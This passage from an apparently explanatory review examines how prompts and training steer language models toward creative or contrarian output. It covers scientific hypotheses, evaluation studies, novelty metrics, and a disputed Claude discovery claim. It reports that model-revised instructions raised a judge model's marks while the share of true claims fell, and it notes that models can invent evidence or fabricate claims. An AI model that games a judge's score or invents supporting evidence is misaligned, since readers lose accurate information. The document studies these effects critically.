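Developers could also train a model to be more original, but *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes a "creative paradox". Training on examples of creative success makes the model more likely to repeat them, and once repeated they are no longer new. This paradox concerns training rather than the wording of a request, so it doesn't explain why the "creative" prompt lowered the noun score, although both problems can lead to stock answers.

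In their solution, a priming model reads the user's prompt and writes a short piece of advice, called a primer. A second model, the response model, then answers with the primer in its context. Only the priming model is trained, so training never directly rewards a particular answer.

In one example, the prompt asks for the first thing a time traveller notices in a new era. Without a primer, the model describes a shimmering futuristic sky. The primer tells it to choose a single object that shouldn't exist in that era and to avoid vague descriptions of advanced technology. The model then describes an obsidian tablet threaded with a metal that nobody at the time could have made. This primer is more like an instruction to question the accepted view than a persona, but it opposes the model's usual answer rather than the view of experts.

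Training works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the priming model writes eight primers.
2. The response model writes eight answers for each primer.
3. Each answer gets a creativity score, which is its average distance from the untrained model's answers multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1.
4. The primer's reward is the average creativity score, multiplied by how much its answers differ from each other and from the answers to the other primers. Further factors reward primers that are specific, well written and different from one another.
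5. Training makes primers more likely if their reward is above the average of the eight, and less likely if it is below.

Because the factors are multiplied, a very unusual but incoherent answer scores close to zero, and so does a polished answer that everyone gives.

The researchers tested the method on 100 open-ended prompts, with 64 answers to each from Qwen3-8B. They compared it with two methods, DGRPO and DARLING, that train the response model directly. A separate model grouped answers that meant much the same thing, and the last column counts the groups left after removing answers of low quality or too close to the usual ones:

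| Method | Quality (out of 100) | Distinct answers | Distinct answers that are also good and unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No primer | 90.5 | 18.1 | not applicable |
| Untrained priming model | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Here "unusual" means unusual for that model, as in Boden's P-creativity.

As evidence for the paradox, Albalak and colleagues report that when DGRPO learned from more answers per prompt, overall creativity improved up to 32 answers and fell at 64. This fits the prediction, but they tested a single method on a small model, and ordinary over-training could produce a similar pattern.

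The trained primers also worked on models that weren't used to train them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, and quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Across four commercial models, the number of distinct answers increased 4.5 to 10 times.

Much of this may come from varying the prompt. Each of the 64 primed answers had its own primer, while the unprimed model received the same text 64 times. Even the untrained priming model raised the average distance between Qwen's answers from 12.3 to 20.6 on a 100-point scale, and training the priming model raised it to 33.4. None of the main comparisons gave the model 64 different ordinary personas, which would be an easy alternative and, judging by the fitness products, a strong one.

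A model assigns the quality score using criteria such as coherence, clarity and following the instructions. The criteria also include surprise, which is odd because the score is meant to balance novelty. The score doesn't measure factual accuracy, which matters much more for an answer about how cholera spreads than for a story about a time traveller.

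## What steering does to the quality of scientific hypotheses

Persona and contrarian prompts can make a model's scientific ideas look more original, but there is little evidence that they make them more likely to be right. In the closest test of this so far, instructions that ruled out "obvious" claims reduced the share of claims that were true by about half to two thirds.

### Five tests of a hypothesis

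A good hypothesis has to pass several tests, and passing one says little about the others. The table applies five of them to the earlier guess that cholera bacteria reach kitchens as dust:

| Test | Question | The dust hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| New | Has anyone proposed it before? | Unknown without a literature search |
| Consistent with known evidence | Does it fit what researchers have already observed? | It would have to explain why deaths in Snow's London depended on the water company |
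| Testable | Could any result count against it? | Yes, for example if kitchen dust never contains live bacteria |
| Feasible | Could a real team run the test? | Probably |
| Borne out | Did the test support it? | Unknown until someone runs it |

A good contrarian hypothesis contradicts the accepted view but still fits the evidence. John Snow's theory that contaminated water spread cholera went against what most physicians believed, but it agreed with the death counts. A prompt that tells a model to reject the accepted view should therefore also tell it to propose hypotheses that fit the observations.

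The prompt in *Before the Action* (2026) asks models for hypotheses that stay within the supplied evidence, are specific, valuable and not obvious, and claim no more than the evidence supports.

A single overall score hides trade-offs between these tests. A hypothesis that gets 8 for novelty and 3 for feasibility has the same average, 5.5, as one that gets 4 and 7. When people give an overall score themselves, it also depends on what they value. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but very weakly with their ratings for feasibility (0.10).

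For the 6,749 scientists in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, by contrast, willingness to adopt an idea depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true. This rating had a weight of 0.31 in the statistical model, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A prompt that made ideas more novel but less probable could therefore appeal to the reviewers while making the scientists less willing to adopt those ideas.

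### Model ideas against researchers' ideas

In the best-known comparison of research ideas from models and people, Si and colleagues had 49 natural language processing researchers each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. The ideas covered seven topics, including factuality, coding and social bias. For each human idea, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic.

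The system retrieved related papers, drafted 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament judged by the model. In a third condition, one of the researchers picked the best model ideas by hand. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that the writing wouldn't give away its source. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with these average scores out of 10:

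| | Human ideas | Model ideas | Model ideas picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Its deficit in feasibility was not significant in any of these analyses. The study therefore supports, with any confidence, only the first half of the summary people often give it, "more novel but less feasible".

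The human ideas probably weren't the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas were good or bad 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study compares a model with people, not one prompt with another. It is relevant to steering because it shows that a model can already score well for novelty without a persona or contrarian instruction, so the model may need more help with other qualities.

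### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how good the ideas were once carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers judged the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

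| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before → after | Model ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also finished below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences weren't significant when each project counted once. The study therefore shows that the model's early lead disappeared, but not that its ideas ended up worse.

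Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once there were results, reviewers could see when it didn't, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Changes to the plans might explain part of the fall, since the researchers replaced human judges with cheaper automatic scoring for six of the model's ideas, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

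The fall in novelty is odd, because the central method of each idea stayed the same. Perhaps confident wording in a proposal makes a small change sound larger than it is, and the finished experiment shows how small it is. If so, novelty ratings of untested proposals are a poor way to judge a prompt, especially one that encourages bold language.

### Newer models

Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model. A limited search found no direct replication with newer models, but *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison. Six models, four of them released in 2026, wrote research proposals using only literature published up to the end of 2025. Eleven reviewers then assessed 96 of these proposals and 96 papers from 2026, without being told which was which.

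On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored nearly as well as the papers for presentation (58 against 63), but much worse for expected success (50 against 71). DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. The older ideas showed the same weakness when they were carried out, although here the reviewers were predicting success without anyone running the experiments.

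This comparison was harder on the models than Si's because the human work had been carried through to a paper, rather than thought up for a study. The blinding was also weak. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and may have marked down work they suspected came from a model.

### Prompts used for scientific ideas

None of these comparisons tested a persona or contrarian prompt. The survey by Shahhosseini and colleagues covers three kinds of prompt that researchers use to steer scientific ideas:

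- Role priming gives the model an identity, such as a natural scientist.
- Constraints rule out the usual solution. In Denial Prompting, for example, the model writes a program, then has to write it again without a technique it used, and the list of forbidden techniques grows.
- Adversarial queries tell the model to challenge a central assumption of the field. Bit-Flip-Spark turns this into a procedure.

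The survey's figures for role priming come from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who adapted a psychological test of creativity and had a language model mark the answers. An instruction to be creative raised the novelty score from 3.78 to 4.05, and a natural-scientist persona scored 4.23. Generic roles scored about 4.1, so most of the gain didn't depend on the role being a scientist.

The effect on the value of the ideas is less clear. The persona scored 4.62 for "valueness", but the survey gives a baseline of 4.46 in one comparison and 4.68 in another, so this could be a gain or a loss. A high score also wouldn't show that the ideas are true, because Shahhosseini and colleagues calculate it by averaging fluency, flexibility and elaboration, which reward the number, variety and detail of ideas.

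Constraints are easier to evaluate in programming, where anyone can run the code to see if it still works. The survey gives no comparable evidence that ruling out familiar answers or challenging an assumption leads to true hypotheses. Overall, it concludes that prompts mostly redistribute a model's existing knowledge and produce little deeper novelty.

### Predicting papers that come later

One way to test hypotheses without running every experiment is to hide recent literature from a model and see whether its ideas anticipate what researchers went on to publish. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, applied this to 200 ideas from Llama-3.3-70B on ten topics in AI:

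1. Choose a cutoff date, in this case June 2023.
2. Have the model write ideas. For half of them, it started from an existing paper and could retrieve others from before the cutoff. For the rest, it received only a topic.
3. Collect papers published after the cutoff. Jiang found 27,589 from the following 30 months.
4. Turn each idea and each paper into an embedding, and find the 20 papers most similar to each idea. A paper counts as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.96.
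5. Score each matching paper with h = 0.6c + 0.4v. Here c is its citation count, rescaled so that the most-cited paper gets 1 and the least-cited gets 0, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise.
6. Give the idea the score of its best match, or zero if it has none.

Suppose an idea matches two papers. One appeared at a leading conference and has c = 0.05, so it scores 0.43. The other appeared elsewhere and has c = 0.3, so it scores 0.18. The idea gets the higher score, 0.43.

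Of the ideas based on retrieved papers, 81% had a match and the average score was 0.297, compared with 42% and 0.119 for the other ideas. A language model judge rated the two groups almost equally for overall quality (7.44 against 7.40 out of 10). Among the ideas based on retrieved papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower for later impact (a correlation of −0.29). Among the other ideas, the correlation was weaker and not significant.

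This is a reason not to use a model's novelty ratings to choose a prompt, but the test has a leakage problem. Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model could have learned about papers from the first six months of the period it was supposed to predict. Jiang describes those six months as a safety margin, but to prevent leakage, the training data must end before that period begins. One of the successes the paper highlights is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that came out in August 2023, within those six months. Leakage is less likely to explain the gap between the two sets of ideas, since the same model wrote both.

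The score also measures impact less well than its name suggests. Ideas based on retrieved papers had a median score of 0.403, about what an idea gets for resembling a conference paper with hardly any citations. And the embeddings mostly capture a paper's topic, so an idea can match a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion.

Researchers have tried several ways to deal with leakage. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) tests its system on papers from October 2025, later than anything in the model's training data. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models about ten recent papers each, and none recognised any of them. This rules out obvious memorisation of those papers, but a model might still have learned a method without being able to name its source.

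Another check is whether a model does worse on papers published after its training data ended. *InquiTree* (2026) found such a drop in every model it tested except DeepSeek-R1. The absence of a drop is less informative, because a model can have seen a paper in training without the test revealing it. In *Test of Time* (2025), models did worse on later papers when they had to fill in missing words from the text, but not when they answered multi-step questions that another model had written from similar papers.

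Even without leakage, a hypothesis that matches no later paper may still be true. *Hakken* (2026), which predicts scientific discoveries, notes that its unmatched predictions may describe discoveries that haven't happened yet. Most hypotheses go unmatched. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026), 5.8% of the hypotheses from the better of two methods matched later papers, compared with 3.0% from the other. This is a particular problem for contrarian ideas, because a correct hypothesis that specialists reject may take years to attract any papers.

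The *IdeaTaste* reviews provide some evidence about whether unmatched ideas are overlooked opportunities. Proposals that no 2026 paper shared scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for matched proposals. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that the unmatched ideas were mostly weaker. However, the reviewers could have shared their field's blind spots, and matching isn't a reliable sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

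### Claims with a known answer

A more direct method is to ask for hypotheses about something researchers have already measured completely. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) used two tables of results from machine-learning experiments. One covers every neural network in a small family of designs. A typical hypothesis is that changing one part of a network helps less when another part is missing. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses of this kind about that table, 198 are true.

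The researchers wanted claims that were both true and unexpected. They had a panel of other models estimate the probability of every claim, adjusted the estimates to fit the true answers overall, and gave each set of about ten claims the score

R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and π is the panel's adjusted probability. A true claim that the panel thought 30% likely adds 0.7, and one it thought 90% likely adds only 0.1. A false claim subtracts whatever probability the panel gave it.

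One procedure improved this score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims, then kept ten, preferring those it rated at least 55% likely to be true but predicted other models would rate below 50%. Compared with asking for ten claims directly, this raised R by 1.77 per set and increased the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. When Sonnet instead kept the claims it rated most likely to be true, the gain disappeared.

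The careful contrarian instruction, which asks for claims the model believes and others doubt, seems to have helped, but it isn't clear that Sonnet followed it. When the researchers asked Sonnet separately for probabilities, it rated only 27% of the kept claims at 55% or higher, compared with 45% of the discarded ones. The gain also came from a few recurring claims. Without the ten that contributed most, the advantage over the original comparison runs was almost zero. Yang and Shi tested the full procedure with only one model on one table.

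A cruder kind of opposition did much worse. The researchers had a model repeatedly revise the instructions to get higher marks for novelty and quality from a judge model. The resulting instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", but those types were the ones most often true. The judge's marks rose, while the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68% across three models and both tables.

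Some of that fall was inevitable because the model could no longer make the safest claims. But the remaining type of claim also became less accurate. On the second table, it was true 80% to 96% of the time when models chose it freely, and 35% to 43% of the time under the new instructions. The ban may not be the only cause, because the optimiser could also change other parts of the procedure, such as the roles it assigned.

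On the first table, these instructions raised Sonnet's R by 0.88 even though many more of its claims were false, because a few unlikely but true claims outweighed a larger number of false ones. Yang and Shi therefore count a rise in R as an improvement only if the share of true claims stays above 80% of its earlier level.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that changes only a contrarian instruction and scores the resulting scientific hypotheses, though such instructions are already in use. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), a system for automated discovery, includes an agent called Diogenes, "the contrarian of the Council". Its prompt requires it to contradict at least one confident hypothesis in every round and to assign probabilities that run against the other agents' apparent consensus, which may differ from what experts believe. Diogenes's stated confidence is likely to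 be less useful because it must be adjusted to suit this role.

An experiment on the effect of a contrarian instruction would need at least five versions of the prompt:

| Prompt | Instruction | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Propose a testable hypothesis | |
| Careful | Propose one, then check it against the evidence and revise it | Extra thought |
| Original | Propose one that nobody has suggested before | A request for novelty |
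| Expert | You are a specialist in this field. Propose one | Having a role |
| Contrarian | Find an assumption in the accepted account that may be wrong, and propose a testable alternative | |

The "careful" prompt is needed because reflection alone can improve hypotheses a lot. In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, a model that reviewed its own proposal was competitive with the full system of speculating and criticising agents, while direct prompting tended to be among the weakest methods on most measures. The prompts should be about equally long, and each should go to the same model with the same background material and the same limits on length and number of drafts.

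The contrarian prompt would have an unfair advantage if the accepted view later turned out to be wrong on every research question. The experiment should therefore include some questions on which later research overturned the accepted view and some on which the view held up, with results reported separately for each group. To reduce the chance that the answers were in the model's training data, that research should have been published after the data was collected.

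An editor should first put all the hypotheses in the same style, and specialists should then score them without knowing which prompt produced each one. The specialists may still recognise a contrarian hypothesis from its content, so they should also guess the prompt. Language models can't yet replace specialists as raters. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any measure. Each hypothesis also needs several raters, because Si's reviewers agreed so little.

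Other reviewers should check the evidence offered for each hypothesis, including whether the cited studies exist and support the claim. They should score the evidence separately from the idea, because a model can invent evidence for a good idea or cite real evidence for a bad one. Evaluators should also count refusals separately.

Researchers should commit to the analysis in advance and report each of the five tests separately. They should also record the model's stated probability that each hypothesis is true, and how many hypotheses predict no effect. Models propose fewer of these than scientists do, and a contrarian prompt might increase the number. Researchers should run experiments on a random sample of hypotheses from each prompt, not just the ones raters liked, to find out which the evidence supports.

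The ratings alone would require a fairly large study. In Si's first experiment, the ideas' average novelty scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. By a standard formula, a study would need about 16 × 1.3² / 0.5², or 108, hypotheses per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two prompts. With five prompts and three reviews per hypothesis, that is roughly 1,600 reviews, or about $40,000 at the $25 per review that Si's team paid. Giving every prompt the same research questions would reduce the number of hypotheses needed.

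Carrying out the ideas would cost far more, about $2,700 in pay per project at the rates in Si's follow-up, not counting computing costs. A sensible first step would be to run the five prompts on Yang and Shi's tables, where checking whether a hypothesis is true costs almost nothing.

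## Measuring whether an output is new

Researchers testing whether a contrarian prompt produces newer hypotheses need a way to score newness, and any score depends on what they compare the hypotheses with. They cannot establish that a hypothesis is H-creative, or new to everyone, because they would have to compare it with everything anyone has ever thought.

The usual methods differ in what they compare an output with, and so in the mistakes they make:

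| Method | Compared with | Calculation | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram novelty | A large body of text, often the training data | How rarely the same word sequences occur there | An old idea in fresh words looks new |
| Embedding distance | A chosen set of texts | 1 − cosine similarity | A new conclusion on a familiar topic looks old |
| Corpus comparison | The usual flow of ideas in a whole corpus | How far the text departs from that flow | An error looks new |
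| Feature-level comparison | Other responses to the same prompt | How much each feature differs | A well-known idea looks new if the other responses lack it |
| Expert or model judge | Whatever the judge remembers | A rating | Work the judge hasn't read looks new |

### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, measured n-gram novelty by predicting each word from the longest run of words before it that also occurs in the training data:

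P(word) = times the word follows that run / times the run occurs

Suppose the longest such run before "dust" is "spreads through", which occurs 1,000 times and is followed by "dust" 20 times. Then P is 0.02. The score for a whole expression is its perplexity, (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(−1/N), which rises as the words become harder to predict. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 have a perplexity of 10.

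Saakyan and colleagues tested whether this score picks out creative writing by having 26 professional writers read passages closely. Half the passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker* and half from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, whose training data is public. The writers gave 8,618 ratings of short expressions, including those from a small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context (which they call pragmaticality).

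A rise of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that an expression counted as creative. But only about 9% of the ratings for the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty were "creative". This is partly because creative expressions are rare. Raters judged an expression original in only 7% of all ratings, so almost any method would select mostly uncreative ones, but 9% is still not much of an improvement. Selecting for high n-gram novelty would also exclude some good writing. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words.

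In the open models' writing, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to fit their context. Each standard deviation increase in novelty lowered the odds of fitting by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2, while human writing showed no such effect. So a prompt that pushes a model toward unusual wording could raise its novelty score and make its writing worse.

Wording is an even less reliable way to judge whether a scientific idea is new. "Contaminated water spreads cholera" would have been a radical claim in 1840, though every word in it was familiar.

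### Distance from earlier texts

Embedding distance, which most automatic scores on creativity tasks use, is less sensitive to exact wording. It can be measured to the nearest reference text or averaged over all of them. The average measures how unusual an idea is within the set, but not whether anyone has had it before. For example, if a model copies the one eccentric paper in a set of 1,000, the copy's average distance is large even though its distance to the nearest paper is zero.

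Embedding distance still depends partly on wording, as Deng's example of eating more fruit showed. *GENIE* (2026) examined several metrics that score novelty with one number and found that they either were affected by wording or measured other properties that sometimes accompany novelty.

Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, compare a text with the way a whole corpus moves from one sentence to the next:

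1. Turn every sentence in the corpus into an embedding, and record the step from each sentence to the next, which is the difference between their embeddings.
2. For a new pair of sentences, find the corpus sentences closest to the first one.
3. Average the steps that follow those corpus sentences, and measure how much they vary.
4. Compute how far the new step departs from that average:

ζ = average of |D_i − μ_i| / σ_i

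Here D is the new step, and μ and σ are the average and spread of the steps in the corpus. The average covers the 50 most important of the 1,024 coordinates.

Kersting and colleagues treat a high ζ score as a sign of confabulation when the corpus is US federal regulations, and as a sign of novelty when it is some 57,000 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Their test on the regulations gives some support to the confabulation reading. When a small model answered questions without seeing the relevant text, ζ averaged 1.23 for answers that a larger model judged supported and 1.58 for those it judged contradicted.

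They present this versatility as a strength. It also means the score measures only how far an output departs from the corpus, and the user decides beforehand whether departure is good or bad. When a prompt asks for new scientific claims, evaluators need both readings at once, because some departures will be discoveries and others mistakes.

In the paper's toy example, the "corpus" is a set of paths that projectiles would follow without air resistance. Another path that obeys the same physics gets a ζ of 0.277, while a path with air resistance gets 133, which marks it as ungrounded. But real projectiles meet air resistance, so the path marked as ungrounded is closer to the truth. A correct contrarian hypothesis could score just as badly against a literature that shares a false assumption.

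### Comparing one feature at a time

A single number doesn't explain what is new about a response. A story might have an unusual setting and a stock plot, or a hypothesis might propose a new mechanism and test it in the standard way. *GENIE* scores such features separately:

1. A model lists the features that matter for the task, and software groups similar ones together. For stories, the researchers used six, including plot, setting and style.
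2. A model writes questions about the prompt, such as where the story takes place, and another step assigns each question to one feature.
3. A model extracts the answers from the new response and from a chosen population of other responses.
4. A model judges how similar each pair of answers is, on a four-point scale.

The novelty of a response on question q is then

novelty(q) = average of (1 − similarity) between its answer and each answer in the population

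and a feature's score is the average over its questions. In an invented example, a story set in a lighthouse might score 0.8 for setting if most of the others take place in cities, and 0.2 for plot if they all end with the same reunion.

The experiment's population was 3,404 stories by 21 models. The score detected when researchers changed one feature of a story, but didn't register a change when they only paraphrased it. The model that judged similarity agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The score could help test contrarian prompts because it could distinguish a new mechanism from an old one in bolder language. *GENIE* suggests motivation and methodology as possible features for scientific work, but its experiments cover only stories.

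The score measures only how new an output is relative to the chosen population. A plot common in published fiction could score as new if the 21 models in that population seldom write it. *GENIE* also deliberately leaves quality out of the score, so it had to remove incoherent stories first.

### Asking a judge

An expert can recognise a familiar idea in unfamiliar words, which is an advantage over counting n-grams. But the expert compares the idea with what they have read and remember, which nobody can inspect.

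Experts may also disagree about what is original. The writers in Saakyan's study scored 0.78 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, which corresponds to pairs giving the same verdict about 89% of the time. However, two people who each called a random 7% of expressions original would agree about 87% of the time. The writers therefore agreed mainly that most expressions were ordinary. (Saakyan and colleagues chose this measure because the usual alternatives can look misleadingly poor when one label is rare.)

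Model judges are cheaper, and on a separate set of writing, their novelty ratings matched experts' preferences better than an n-gram score did. They were worse at spotting expressions that didn't fit their context. These results for prose may not carry over to science. In Jiang's test, a model judge tended to give higher novelty ratings to ideas that later had less impact. Giving a judge a search engine would help with published work that was missing from its training data or that it didn't retain from training, but not with unpublished work.

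### Scoring novelty and error together

If novelty scores reward mistakes, one remedy is to score mistakes too. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with HIC-Bench, a benchmark of 100 open-ended tasks in ten fields. One task, for example, is to design a transport system that uses quantum levitation. Each answer is limited to 70 tokens.

Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, mark each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value, and say whether it contains a hallucination. An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it gets at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contains a factual error, breaks a scientific principle or misses the question. With I and D as the shares of intelligent and defective answers, the composite score is

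score = 0.6 × I + 0.4 × (1 − D − I)

which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2 × I − 0.4 × D. A model that gives only dull, correct answers therefore gets 40%, and one extra defective answer cancels out two extra intelligent ones. Most of the models scored between 37% and 44%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 50%, because 52.6% of its answers counted as intelligent and 1.2% as defective.

The label "intelligent hallucination" depends only on the three marks. An answer can receive it without containing anything false or unsupported, so an original, accurate proposal would qualify. One of the paper's examples is a proposal to embed levitation grids in roads so that vehicles can hover. "Hallucination" is an odd word for this, because the proposal is impractical but doesn't present a false claim as fact.

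The judge models received only the question and the answer, so their marks for originality don't rest on outside evidence. Their instructions reserve a 5 for a "Breakthrough idea with no direct precedent", which in practice means that the judge recalled no precedent. Both judges were also among the six models being tested, though they marked answers in separate conversations to reduce favouritism.

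Human reviewers checked 600 answers, all in the field of artificial intelligence. They agreed with about 85% of the judges' "intelligent" labels and 96% of the "defective" ones. (The paper also reports that the judges identified 87.4% of the answers that people considered intelligent, but its totals give about 97%.) This is decent agreement, but it doesn't establish that the answers were new, because the reviewers assessed accuracy, feasibility and value, and the paper describes no literature search.

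This weakness affects the benchmark's main result about prompts. A strict prompt required answers to be feasible, logically rigorous, novel and valuable, and a relaxed prompt dropped the first two requirements. On GPT-4o, relaxing the prompt raised the share of intelligent answers from 9.6% to 18.6% and cut the share of defective ones from 1.3% to 0.5%. The other five models' results moved in the same directions. Yang and colleagues conclude that creativity and correctness can improve together. They may be right, but the relaxed prompt might also have produced bolder answers whose faults the judges didn't recognise.

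*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Whiteboard, a benchmark that defines seven kinds of imagination and ten kinds of hallucination and scores each answer for both. Each prompt supplies a small, closed set of material: a story prompt comes with a sheet of facts, a practical problem with a list of available tools, and a request for a hypothesis with numbered pieces of evidence to cite. The main scores are computed without model judges, using fixed rules, word lists, embeddings and, for code, hidden tests.

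An unusual answer earns credit only to the extent that the prompt supports it:

imagination score = raw novelty × support, where support runs from 0 to 1

An output with raw novelty of 0.8 and support of 0.5, for example, scores 0.4. In one story, a character escapes from a building by feeling for cracks in a marble floor. The fact sheet mentions both the cracks and her sense of touch, so the twist counts as imagination. In another, a character uses the weight of some coins to work out which market stall they came from. The fact sheet gives no basis for this, so it counts as hallucination.

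Tang and colleagues ran 79 models on the same 80 prompts and looked for correlations between kinds of imagination and kinds of hallucination, using three versions of the scores. Of 189 correlations, 23 passed all their statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative. Models that were better at one kind of imagination therefore tended to hallucinate less in the related way. They call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination.

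That conclusion is too strong. Only six of the 22 negative correlations come from the raw scores. The other 16 use scores that already reward support, and seven of those also subtract part of the hallucination score from the imagination score, which could itself produce a negative correlation. Two people's ratings of the answers matched Whiteboard's fairly well on each scale, but the correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.14 in their ratings, too weak to distinguish from zero, compared with −0.41 in Whiteboard's. A plausible reading is that models that follow instructions well do better on both scales, since both reward staying within the rules of the prompt.

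Whiteboard's labels are easier to audit than HIC-Bench's, but "support" means support from evidence in the prompt. Apart from the tests that run code, the benchmark doesn't check claims against anything outside the prompt. A true discovery that isn't on the evidence sheet would count against the model, and a false statement on the sheet would still count as support.

### Three claims about cholera

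An invented example shows why better novelty metrics wouldn't solve this. Suppose a laboratory has measured how long cholera bacteria survive in dried river silt but hasn't published the result. A model with access to the measurements makes three claims:

- Contaminated water spreads cholera.
- Cholera bacteria survive for nine days in dried river silt.
- Cholera bacteria survive for nine days in dried rice husks.

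The first claim is old and true. The second is new, and the laboratory's measurements support it. The model made up the third, which nobody has ever tested. The scores might look like this:

| | Water | Silt | Rice husks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity against published papers | 4 | 60 | 62 |
| Distance to the nearest paper | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Features that differ from other answers, out of 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
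| Expert's novelty rating, out of 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Do any measurements support it? | Yes | Yes | No |

Every novelty metric separates the old claim from the other two, but none separates the supported claim from the fabricated one. A more precise metric would also fail if it used only the wording of the claims and the published papers. If the laboratory had tested rice husks instead of silt, the fabricated claim would be the supported one and vice versa, but the wording and the papers would be the same, so the metric would give the same scores.

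A joint score could distinguish the two claims only if it were calculated using the measurements. Whiteboard's approach would work if the prompt included them, but a HIC-Bench judge would have to rely on how plausible each material sounds. A contrarian prompt that makes a model invent more claims can therefore raise its average novelty on any of these metrics without leading to any more discoveries.

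### An enzyme system and an unpublished thesis

Even the narrower question of whether anyone has had an idea before can be impossible to answer from the literature. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function is still unknown.

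Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent reported a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists then analysed and tested the finding.

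Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. He had studied the enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, adds that he says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude.

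Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It also said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

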